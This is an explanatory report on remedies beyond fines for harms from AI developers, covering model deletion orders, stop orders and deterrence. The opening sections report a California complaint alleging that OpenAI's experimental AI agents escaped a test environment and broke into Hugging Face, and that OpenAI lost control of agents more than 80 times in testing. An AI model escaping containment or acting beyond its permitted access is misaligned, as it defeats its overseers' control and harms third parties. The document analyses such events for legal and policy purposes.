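# Remedies beyond fines for harms from AI developers

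## What these remedies are and why regulators use them

A remedy is what a court or regulator orders after a breach of the law, or to prevent one. The most familiar remedy is a fine, but an authority can often also order a company that develops artificial intelligence to destroy a trained model, take a service off the market, redesign a product, publish information, pay for a public campaign or admit an outside monitor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first made a company delete algorithms along with the data behind them in 2019, in a case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. By late 2026, California was asking a court for sweeping changes at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

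Most of these orders take one of two legal forms. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys can be punished for contempt of court. A consent order is also binding, but the company agrees to its terms with the regulator, usually without admitting fault, so both sides avoid a trial.

An authority can seek several remedies in one case, as California did against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about its safeguards. Abatement means ending a public nuisance, and civil penalties are fines. According to *California sues OpenAI,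 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. This remedy is called disgorgement. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

Six remedies go beyond fines and disgorgement:

- A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a trained model as well as the data behind it.
- A stop order suspends, restricts or withdraws an AI service or model, for a time or for good.
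- A conduct order lets a company keep operating but changes its product, its procedures or its governance.
- Mandated disclosure obliges a company to publish information or report it to an authority.
- A compelled campaign makes a company run public messages, at its own cost, about its conduct or people's rights.
- A monitor is an independent person or team placed in a company to check that it obeys an order and to report on it.

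Regulators developed most of these tools for ordinary harms such as misuse of personal data. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also raise concern about frontier-level risk, which is the risk of very large harm from a mass cyberattack, a biological attack, or loss of human control. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, defines a similar concept, catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer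 or user.

### When a fine deters and when it does not

Call the gain from a breach G, the fine F, and the chance that an authority catches and punishes the company p. On average the breach costs the company p × F, so the fine deters only if

p × F > G.

If a company stands to gain $100 million from breaking the law and has a one in ten chance of punishment, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. For an AI developer, the gain is often time. California alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models while experimenting with them, and put rapid development ahead of safety. If that is right, OpenAI gained time, which is hard for a court to put a dollar value on.

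*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article, explains why fines alone tend to fall short when a company builds a model from unlawful data. The company usually wanted the data to build something, so if it keeps the model, it may keep most of what it gained from the violation. A legislature could in theory set fines high enough to cancel that gain, but there is no particular reason to think existing fines come close. Even a fine that high doesn't stop the company from using the model. If using it brings no further penalty, the company will probably keep doing so, and any harm from its use will continue.

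In 2019, for example, the FTC fined Google for harvesting children's data through YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, partly because the fine would not take away the value that YouTube's predictive algorithm had gained from the data. The law firm Locke Lord suggests that the FTC's later turn to deletion orders may reflect complaints from consumer advocates that fines had not deterred large technology companies.

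Deletion targets the company's gain from the breach. If a company that is caught also loses a model worth V, the breach is profitable only if G exceeds p × (F + V). When all of the model's value comes from the unlawful data, V equals G, and deletion takes back exactly what the company gained. That alone does not deter the breach, because a company that escapes detection keeps everything. But FTC orders have covered models built "in whole or in part" from the data, so V can be far larger than G. If the unlawful data accounts for $100 million of a $5 billion model's value, and the chance of detection is one in ten, the company faces an expected loss of $500 million from deletion. Wilf-Townsend warns that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate because of this gap between V and G.

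Disclosure and monitors raise p, the chance of detection, and in this calculation doubling p has the same effect as doubling the fine. The Hugging Face attack suggests how low p can be. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack days later. The state says that OpenAI has since admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give details of every incident it knows about. A regulator with no right to information would be unlikely to find such incidents.

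A stop order does not depend on the inequality, because it removes a company's ability to do harm whatever its motives. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how on June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, without anyone having to work out what fine would have persuaded it to do so.

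Conduct orders both block a particular way of causing harm and deter a second offence, because breaking an order brings its own penalties. Compelled information campaigns put pressure on the company through its users, who may leave, complain or use rights they did not know they had.

All this assumes that a company knows it may be breaking the law and weighs the risk. A developer that misjudges what its own model can do hasn't weighed that risk, so a larger fine helps only to the extent that it makes the developer more careful in general.

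### Fines against the revenue of a frontier developer

SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals just under eight minutes of revenue.

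The cap was $10 million, which would have been about 78 minutes, before an amendment to the bill lowered it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them at up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million, then $300 million. Unlike a flat cap, which weighs least on the largest companies, such a penalty grows with the scale of the project.

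The European Union's AI Act also scales its fines with turnover, capping them for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its current quarterly rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be $2.04 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. The European Commission can separately have a model withdrawn from the market.

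The fine would equal eleven days of revenue, but it is large relative to profit. It is about twice Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The fine would not threaten the company's survival, because it is 1.4% of the $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

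Whether a $2.04 billion fine would deter a breach depends on how much the company gains from the breach. For illustration, say that skipping a safety test puts the company one month ahead. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so a month's lead is worth roughly $1.8 billion in extra revenue over a quarter. At Anthropic's reported 15% adjusted operating margin, the gain is about $270 million, and the fine deters the breach if the chance of punishment is above 13%. If the lead lasts a year, the gain is four times as large and the chance must be above 53%. One SB 53 penalty would not deter the breach even if punishment were certain.

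Fast growth weakens the European fine, however, because the AI Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after 13-fold growth. That implies about $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025. A fine of 3% of that would be less than $80 million, or about ten hours of revenue at the current rate. Including the last quarter of 2025 would raise the figure somewhat, but a fine in 2026 would still be far below $2 billion.

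### How to tell whether a remedy worked

A company may comply fully with an order without making the public any safer. Whether a remedy worked depends on five things: whether the company changed its behaviour, whether it would have changed anyway, whether the change lasted, whether other companies followed, and whether the change is relevant to frontier-level risk.

The first is usually the easiest to see. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic trained a classifier (a filter that screens requests) to block the safeguard bypass the government had pointed to. Full access returned on July 1.

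Establishing what the company would have done anyway is much harder. OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the Hugging Face attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. No court had ordered it to take these steps. If a judge later requires stronger safeguards, some of the improvement will already be in place and should not be credited to the order. The Attorney General might answer that the state had been sending OpenAI subpoenas, and that the prospect of a lawsuit pushed the company to act. The company's own initiative and legal pressure could both have contributed, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

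Orders also lose their effect over time. In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in a case about its violation of an earlier order. Chopra has argued that many large companies treat orders as suggestions and repeat offences as a cost of doing business.

The law firm Locke Lord advises businesses that build AI to keep several databases, some without the riskier data, so that a deletion order would do them less damage. This advice is evidence that the remedy changes plans even at companies that no regulator has acted against. It is weaker evidence that these companies collect less data unlawfully, because the advice is as much about limiting the damage from an order as about preventing violations.

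Frontier-level risk needs separate attention because a remedy can succeed in every other respect without reducing it. Early FTC deletion orders concerned a photo storage app and a weight-loss app that collected children's data. Full and lasting compliance by both companies would not have affected whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Remedies that arrive after the harm

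Courts can issue injunctions to prevent harm, but most remedies are available only after a breach, once there is evidence of it, and often require a judge's approval. For example, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California sued nearly four months later.

Perez studied how often anyone steps in to halt a harmful AI system. Two language models independently coded some 1,400 incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez retained, no one stopped the system. The coding may contain errors, but the figure would have to be badly wrong for most of these systems to have been stopped. Only seven of 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping.

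The delay is tolerable for many harms, because a company can compensate the people it injured, and the threat of having to do so gives it a reason to take care beforehand. This does not work for the largest harms. A company cannot pay more than it has, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Payment also cannot undo some harms. A deletion order cannot recall a model that has escaped, because its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it up, can be copied like any file. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." If they are right, a remedy would help only if it took effect before control was lost.

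*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls the difficulty of acting beforehand an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having developers disclose evidence about risk and letting government bodies verify it. However, the law did not cover the July attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers must send the state regular summaries of their own risk assessments, but a loss of control is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury.

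## Model deletion orders and the companies that received them

The best-known model deletion order dates from 2021 and concerns Everalbum, a San Francisco company whose photo storage app, Ever, had a face recognition feature called Friends. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would scan faces only if they turned the feature on, when it ran by default and users could not turn it off. The FTC also alleged that the company promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum also sold face recognition through a second business, Paravision. Sorenson recounts in Harvard's *JOLT Digest* that the company used Ever customers' photos to develop this technology and marketed it to clients that included police forces and the military.

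### What Everalbum had to do

Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. The term includes photos of people, voice recordings and typing patterns.

The order was broad mainly because its definition included models developed "in whole or in part" with Ever photos. A single Ever photo among millions of lawfully obtained ones would be enough to include a model. The definition applied regardless of a model's purpose, so the order covered Paravision's commercial products as well as the Friends feature.

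Everalbum also had to delete its face embeddings, the strings of numbers that a computer derives from a picture of a face, but it could keep those of any user who gave express consent within 90 days. The order contains no such exception for models, so the company would have had to destroy those it had already trained even if every Ever user had agreed. A company can sort embeddings by user but cannot do the same with a trained model, which mixes everyone's data together.

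Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete the embeddings and the models. It had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The order did not require technical proof or an inspection by an outside expert, and deletion is hard to check without either. To check compliance, the FTC could still demand records and further sworn reports within ten days, interview willing staff, and send its own people to pose as customers. The order runs for 20 years, and each violation can bring civil penalties.

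Under an exception in its order, Everalbum could keep anything that another legal duty required it to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC what it was holding and why. Once the duty ended, it had 30 days to confirm deletion. This exception could matter a great deal for a larger developer, because a company facing years of copyright litigation might have to preserve a model for most of that time.

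The order binds Everalbum, its successors, its staff and anyone knowingly acting with them. One weakness is that it does not require them to recall models that customers had already received.

### Rite Aid's deletion order and five-year ban

The FTC went further in its December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities. Employees who acted on these matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

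Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, half the time Everalbum had for its models. HIPAA Journal reports that the company also had 60 days to identify every third party that had received the photos or videos and tell each one to delete them. This instruction does not bind a third party as an order would, but the recipient at least learns from it that the material is tainted.

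The settlement also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had relied on outside vendors for its system, so without the ban it could have bought a replacement right away. For a company that trains its own models, deletion imposes a cost that a ban does not, because the company has to pay to train them again.

Neither measure seems to have changed what happened in Rite Aid's stores. The company said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. It was already in bankruptcy proceedings when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

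### The FTC's cases from 2019 to 2024

Two years before its settlement with Everalbum, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete what it had built from unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers still sometimes describe Everalbum as the start of the practice. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), for example, wrote that the settlement appeared to be the first to require such deletion. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not respond to the FTC's complaint, so Everalbum was the first working business to accept such a term. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) notes that earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. Chopra called the change a "course correction".

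The main cases compare as follows.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Took Facebook users' data through a personality quiz that promised not to collect identifying details | Data and algorithms | The company was already bankrupt |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Photos, face embeddings and models | It had closed the Ever app in 2020 |
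| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' consent | Data and models | WW paid a $1.5 million penalty |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected pupils' data through an education platform without valid consent and used it for advertising | Data and models | It had left the US market, and the FTC suspended a $6 million penalty because it could not pay |
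| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | Kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests | Data only | Amazon paid a $25 million penalty |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff watch customers' home videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Videos, face data and models | Ring paid $5.8 million for refunds |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used inaccurate face recognition without reasonable safeguards | Images and models | It had stopped using the system in 2020 |
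| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to protect users from tracking | Data, and products and algorithms built from it | It had closed the subsidiary that sold the data in 2020, and paid $16.5 million |

Unlike the other companies in this section, Amazon was allowed to keep the models it had already trained. Its order barred it from using recordings and location data to create or improve models once the data were due for deletion. Such an order protects people from future use of their data but lets the developer keep whatever it has already learned from that data.

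Little is publicly known about whether these companies complied. They send their sworn statements to the FTC, and the Everalbum order, for example, does not require anyone to publish them. The FTC has not announced that any of the eight broke its deletion terms, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the companies obeyed or nobody found a violation.

In five of the eight cases, the company had gone bankrupt, left the market, closed the relevant business or stopped using the system before the order arrived. By then the model was probably worth little to the company, so losing it was a weak deterrent. When Everalbum settled, it said its newest face recognition model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever users. The company had already retrained, and Paravision went on selling face recognition. The order may still have mattered, since the company knew it was under investigation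 when it retrained, but the order did not force a working product off the market.

### The FTC's power to order deletion

No US statute expressly allows the FTC to order a company to delete a model. The FTC relies on its general powers to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits. It can bring a case in its own administrative system and order a company to stop the practice, as it did with Everalbum. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the agency has wide discretion over these remedies, and that courts should interfere only if a remedy has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. The FTC can also go to a federal court under Section 13(b) of the Act to ask for a permanent injunction. The children's cases also rest on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which allows civil penalties for a first offence.

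In April 2021, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC's power to seek a "permanent injunction" does not allow it to seek money. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in the case to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. For an ordinary first violation of Section 5, the FTC cannot impose a civil penalty, and it can no longer use Section 13(b) to recover the profits. It can still obtain money by other routes, some of them slower, and companies can agree to pay, as Ring and Avast did.

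This makes deletion more useful to the FTC, because an order to destroy a model does not require the company to pay anyone, but it also gives companies an argument against the remedy. Weil reports that Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, justified the Everalbum order by comparing it with disgorgement. She reasoned that the agency routinely made companies give up money they had earned by deception and could apply the same principle to data. After *AMG*, a company could reply that a court injunction under Section 13(b) is meant to prevent future violations, and that taking away the product of a past violation is still disgorgement. The FTC would probably answer that a company continues to profit from people's data for as long as it uses the model, so deletion ends a continuing wrong. That answer is stronger for a model that still identifies people from their faces than for a general-purpose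 model in which the unlawful data left no detectable trace.

No court is known to have decided whether the FTC has the authority to order model deletion, largely because companies have settled through consent orders. Everalbum waived "all rights to seek judicial review" as part of its agreement, and settling companies normally do the same. A small company has little reason to spend years in court defending an obsolete model, but the developer of a frontier model worth billions of dollars would have a strong reason to. The first court test of the FTC's authority may well involve a frontier model, where the most is at stake.

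### Alipay's scoring model

South Korea has ordered the destruction of a model in a case involving much larger companies. In January 2025 its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sanctioned the payment app Kakao Pay, Apple, and Alipay, a Singapore-based company that processed payments for Apple. Alipay had built a model that gave each Kakao Pay user a "non-sufficient funds" score, which estimated whether they would have enough money to cover App Store purchases. Apple used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases individually or together.

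According to the PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about some 16 million users in three batches between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the scoring model. The 24 types of data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and counts of recent payments and transfers. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people, and Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model. The data covered Android users too, and users of Apple devices made up less than 20% of the total. No other Korean payment method linked to Apple accounts used Alipay's scoring, which suggests that Apple could have managed without it.

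The PIPC fined the two companies responsible for the users' data. Kakao Pay's fine was 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million), or about ten US cents for each person affected, and Apple's was 2.4 billion won. The PIPC did not fine Alipay, which had turned the data into a product, but ordered it to destroy the model "to address the root cause" of the violations.

Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions against it, arguing that it had only outsourced a calculation, which under Korean law does not require the same consent as giving data to a third party. The Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all its claims on June 11, 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court found users had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing, but had not clearly consented to its transfer abroad or its use for scoring. The court also noted that the data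 included people who did not use Apple's services. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* explains that the court regarded Alipay as working for Apple rather than for Kakao Pay, and concluded that Kakao Pay had in effect given its users' data to Apple.

The court reviewed the fine, the corrective order and the publication order against Kakao Pay. It did not rule on the order to destroy the model, which was a separate sanction against Alipay. But the judgment supports the finding behind that order, that the data reached Alipay unlawfully. Kakao Pay has appealed, according to Kang (2026) in *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*, and a higher court would weaken that finding if it accepted the outsourcing argument. Kang also reports that financial regulators have notified Kakao Pay of a separate fine of about 13 billion won over the same conduct, and that the police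 are investigating.

It is not publicly known whether Alipay destroyed the model. In December 2025 the PIPC announced that companies and institutions had dealt with 103 of the 108 orders and recommendations due in the first half of that year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) describes several of these cases, but not Alipay's. The 103 also include cases in which the respondent had only submitted a plan, so the 95% rate would be weak evidence that a particular model had been destroyed. The daily transfers had ended eight months before the PIPC's decision, so the order did not stop them.

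### Clarifai and the OkCupid photos

In April 2026 the American company Clarifai deleted face recognition models it had trained on photos from the dating site OkCupid. News outlets have given different accounts of why. Court papers show that the FTC settled with OkCupid's operator and an affiliate, and that the settlement did not require anyone to delete anything. A summary of TechCrunch's *Clarifai deletes 3 million photos that OkCupid provided*, however, describes the deletion as following an FTC settlement with Clarifai itself.

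The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* traces the case to September 2014, when Clarifai's chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of photos. The founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave it nearly three million user photos, with demographic and location information, although OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. Clarifai paid nothing, and no contract limited what it could do with the data. After the *New York Times* prepared a story about the arrangement in 2019, OkCupid denied helping Clarifai. The FTC opened an investigation and had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information.

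The case ended in a proposed settlement on March 30, 2026, more than 11 years after the transfer. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) binds Humor Rainbow, which runs OkCupid, and Match Group Americas. It bars them from misrepresenting how they handle personal information and requires compliance reports and records. The order does not name Clarifai, and it mentions deletion only to bar the companies from misrepresenting the extent to which they delete data. The FTC did not specifically ask for deletion in its complaint, and it did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

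Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that on April 7 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. The known certification to the FTC concerns only the data, not the models. The FTC may have asked for it informally, or Clarifai may have wanted to avoid a case against itself; the public documents do not show which.

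Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It said it had not shared the data with third parties, which does not rule out that customers received the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that versions could survive elsewhere through licensing or as derivative models, which are made from another model by further training, merging or learning from its outputs. Any model Clarifai trained in 2014 would have been long out of date by 2026, so the company probably lost little by deleting it.

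The FTC could have required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete its copies, as it had required Rite Aid to tell third parties. The agency could not impose a penalty for the violations it alleged, so deletion was one of the few substantial remedies available. Trahan called Clarifai's confirmation "a step in the right direction" but said that the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesperson called the issue baseless.

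### Effects on other companies and on frontier models

The clearest effect outside these cases is on the advice that companies receive, though this does not show that companies have followed it. Locke Lord's suggestion that developers keep separate databases has a Korean counterpart. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, urges companies to keep records that tie each dataset to a lawful basis, and to build systems that let engineers trace and remove particular training data. Good records would help a company avoid unlawful data and help a regulator work out which models to include in an order.

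In Korea, the ruling against Kakao Pay seems to have worried companies more than the order against Alipay. Executives told Asia Business Daily that contracts would now have to prevent foreign partners from using customer data to develop their own platforms. Some expected to review their arrangements for fraud detection, AI and cloud computing. If they do, less data will reach outside developers without consent. The main cause will be the risk of liability for sharing data, and the PIPC's power to order a partner's model destroyed adds to that pressure only indirectly.

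The threat of deletion also depends on how often regulators order it. The OkCupid case, which The Next Web describes as the FTC's first privacy action under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chair, ended without a deletion clause. One settlement does not establish a policy, particularly when it concerns conduct from 2014. But a developer estimating its risk in 2026 would have less reason to expect a deletion order than in 2023, when the FTC obtained four orders covering models or their future training within a year.

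No regulator or court is known to have made a developer delete a frontier model. Most existing orders would be poorly suited to frontier-level risk because they rest on how a company obtained or used personal data, and a model trained on lawful data could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Rite Aid case is the closest precedent, because the FTC mainly alleged that the company had deployed a system without taking reasonable care to prevent harm. The FTC could make the same argument against a developer that released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but it would be asking a court to extend that reasoning from a shop's face recognition system to a far more valuable product.

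In 2025 the frontier developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models.

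## When deleting a whole model is a fair response

Under the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording, a single unlawful item is enough to require deleting a whole model, however little the item contributed. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. It was defensible in the early cases, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised tools largely from data they had misused. But developers train frontier models on a large share of the text on the internet, so under the rule as written, a court could order OpenAI to delete its language models over one unlawful 500-word blog post.

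### One token in a million

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and 10 million of them turn out to be unlawful. That is one token in a million, or about 83 books of average length. If the model is worth $5 billion and every token contributes equally, the unlawful text accounts for $5,000 of its value. Even if each unlawful token contributes a thousand times as much as an average one, the unlawful text accounts for only $5 million.

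Disgorgement would take only the $5 million. US law usually limits it to the net profit from the wrong. The claimant normally has to provide enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of that profit, and its link to the wrong cannot be too remote. Under a "no bad bytes" rule, nobody has to show that the data added anything to the model, or that the company's loss bears any relation to its gain.

How far the loss from deletion exceeds the company's gain depends partly on whether the company can train a replacement. A developer that still has its lawful data can do so, and it then loses the cost of training and the revenue it misses in the meantime, which may be far less than $5 billion. If training costs $200 million, that alone is 40 times the $5 million gain. Even with a one in ten chance of punishment, a penalty just above $50 million would be enough to deter the company, while deletion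 would cost it at least $200 million.

Wilf-Townsend expects such a rule to discourage companies from building useful models and to distort lawsuits. A claimant with a small grievance could threaten a developer's main asset and demand a settlement based on the model's value instead of the claimant's loss. A public agency might hold back in such a case, but a private litigant has little reason to.

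Counting tokens can also understate what a dataset is worth. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee 2025) gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and refined with more than 30,000 legal questions. The questions are a tiny part of what the system learned from, but they probably account for much of its value to lawyers. If a developer obtained material like this unlawfully, deleting the refined model would come close to true disgorgement.

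### If the company keeps the model, breaking the law may pay

Supporters of deletion worry more about penalties that are too weak. Chopra said the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Slaughter and two co-authors called deletion "innovative and promising".

In *Position*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to generative AI, which produces text or images. They argue that a developer breaks the law when it copies a work without permission, and that no later filter or deletion undoes the breach. By the time it filters or deletes anything, the developer has saved the cost of a licence and reached the market sooner. If the worst outcome is an order to delete the source files after the model has learned from them, a developer does better to take the data first and delete it if caught.

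This is a strong objection to remedies that reach only the files, but it doesn't show that the model must be deleted, because a large enough payment would also make the breach unprofitable. Utsunomiya and colleagues themselves rely on *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, a 1940 Supreme Court case under which infringers give up only the profits that the infringement produced. Wilf-Townsend wants much the same limit on deletion. Deletion has a clearer advantage over payment when nobody can put a price on the gain, or when the model will keep causing harm.

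Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC can still order deletion after the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling, because deletion is not really disgorgement: it takes no money from the developer and prevents future use of the model. An agency that relies on this reasoning would have a stronger case if it pointed to future harm rather than past gains.

### A test for judges

Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges decide on deletion much as they decide on other injunctions. They would first estimate roughly the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually fair. Even then, a public agency should take more care than a private claimant. A claimant who wins a deletion order can let the developer pay to keep the model, so a valuable model may survive, but an agency can't easily sell a company permission to keep profiting from a breach.

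Margot Kaminski (2025), who reviewed the articles by Wilf-Townsend and Lee for the online law journal Jotwell, objects that this first step makes regulators put a price on data, when part of deletion's appeal was that they did not have to. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often do, since nobody needs an exact figure to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4. The objection has more force when a developer refines a general model with a small, specialised dataset. Courts could make the developer, which has the training records, prove how much the unlawful data contributed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that US copyright law already does something similar by requiring an infringer to show which of its profits came from something other than the infringement.

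If the unlawful data accounts for only a small part of the model's value, the judge would next consider the developer's culpability. Repeated, knowing violations could justify deletion even when deletion costs the company far more than it gained. For example, the FTC alleged that Amazon repeatedly found over several years that it had failed to delete Alexa location data, and did not fix the problem. A developer that had good reason to trust a supplier's assurances about the data would have a strong argument for keeping its model.

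The judge would then balance the hardships on each side. Courts already do this when someone mistakenly builds slightly over a boundary. If removal would be expensive, they usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land. By the same reasoning, an honest developer with one unlawful token in a million should normally pay and keep its model. But if the model reveals someone's private information and nobody can reliably prevent it, the harm to that person may justify deletion, however small a share of the training data that information is. The judge would also consider the effects on outsiders, such as businesses that depend on the model and other people whose data it might expose.

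Finally, the judge would ask whether a less drastic order could solve the problem, such as one requiring filters on the model's outputs, further training or unlearning. These methods may reduce the harm without eliminating it, so the judge would have to decide how much remaining harm to accept.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

Lee argues that model deletion has become two remedies with different purposes. One responds to unlawful data collection and, like disgorgement, is meant to stop a company from profiting from its own wrongdoing. The other responds to harm from the model's use and resembles a product recall, which can be appropriate even if the maker obtained everything lawfully. She gives a tool that Amazon built to screen job applications as an example that suits the second remedy. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", and removing that bias did not guarantee that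 the tool was free of others. The tool had only one foreseeable use, and Amazon scrapped it.

Lee argues that in the Rite Aid case, the FTC used the remedy for unlawful data to address a harmful use of a model. It ordered the deletion of models derived from Rite Aid's photos, which may not have included the outside vendor's model that ran in the stores. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have solved the whole problem. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had put the system mostly in stores outside plurality-White areas, although 80% of all its stores were in such areas. It also alleged that staff took harsher action than the system recommended. Rite Aid's business was not developing models, so losing any that came from its photos would have done it little harm.

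When a developer buys data from a supplier that broke the law, deletion can punish the wrong company, because the developer loses its model while the supplier may keep its fee. Ordering deletion also assumes that the developer would have had no model without the unlawful data, when it would often have trained nearly the same one.

Deleting a general-purpose model because of a harmful use can also hurt innocent firms, since many products may run on it. If a recruitment tool built on the model discriminates against women, deleting the model also disables an email summariser that runs on it and has harmed nobody. Car recalls are usually narrower. When Takata's airbags proved defective, the recall covered only car models that investigators could confidently link to the fault. Kaminski points out in Jotwell that recalls also range in severity, from warning labels and minor repairs to refunds and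 a halt in production.

Harm to innocent firms is a weaker objection to deletion when a model poses a frontier-level risk. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, every product that gives access to it may be dangerous, including an email summariser. Lee accepts that deletion could be justified when the potential harm is great enough. Wilf-Townsend's test covers only companies that broke the law in obtaining, holding or using data, so it would not settle such a case if all the training data were lawful. A stop order might remove most of the danger without destroying the model, but someone could still steal the weights.

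### Copyright claims against models

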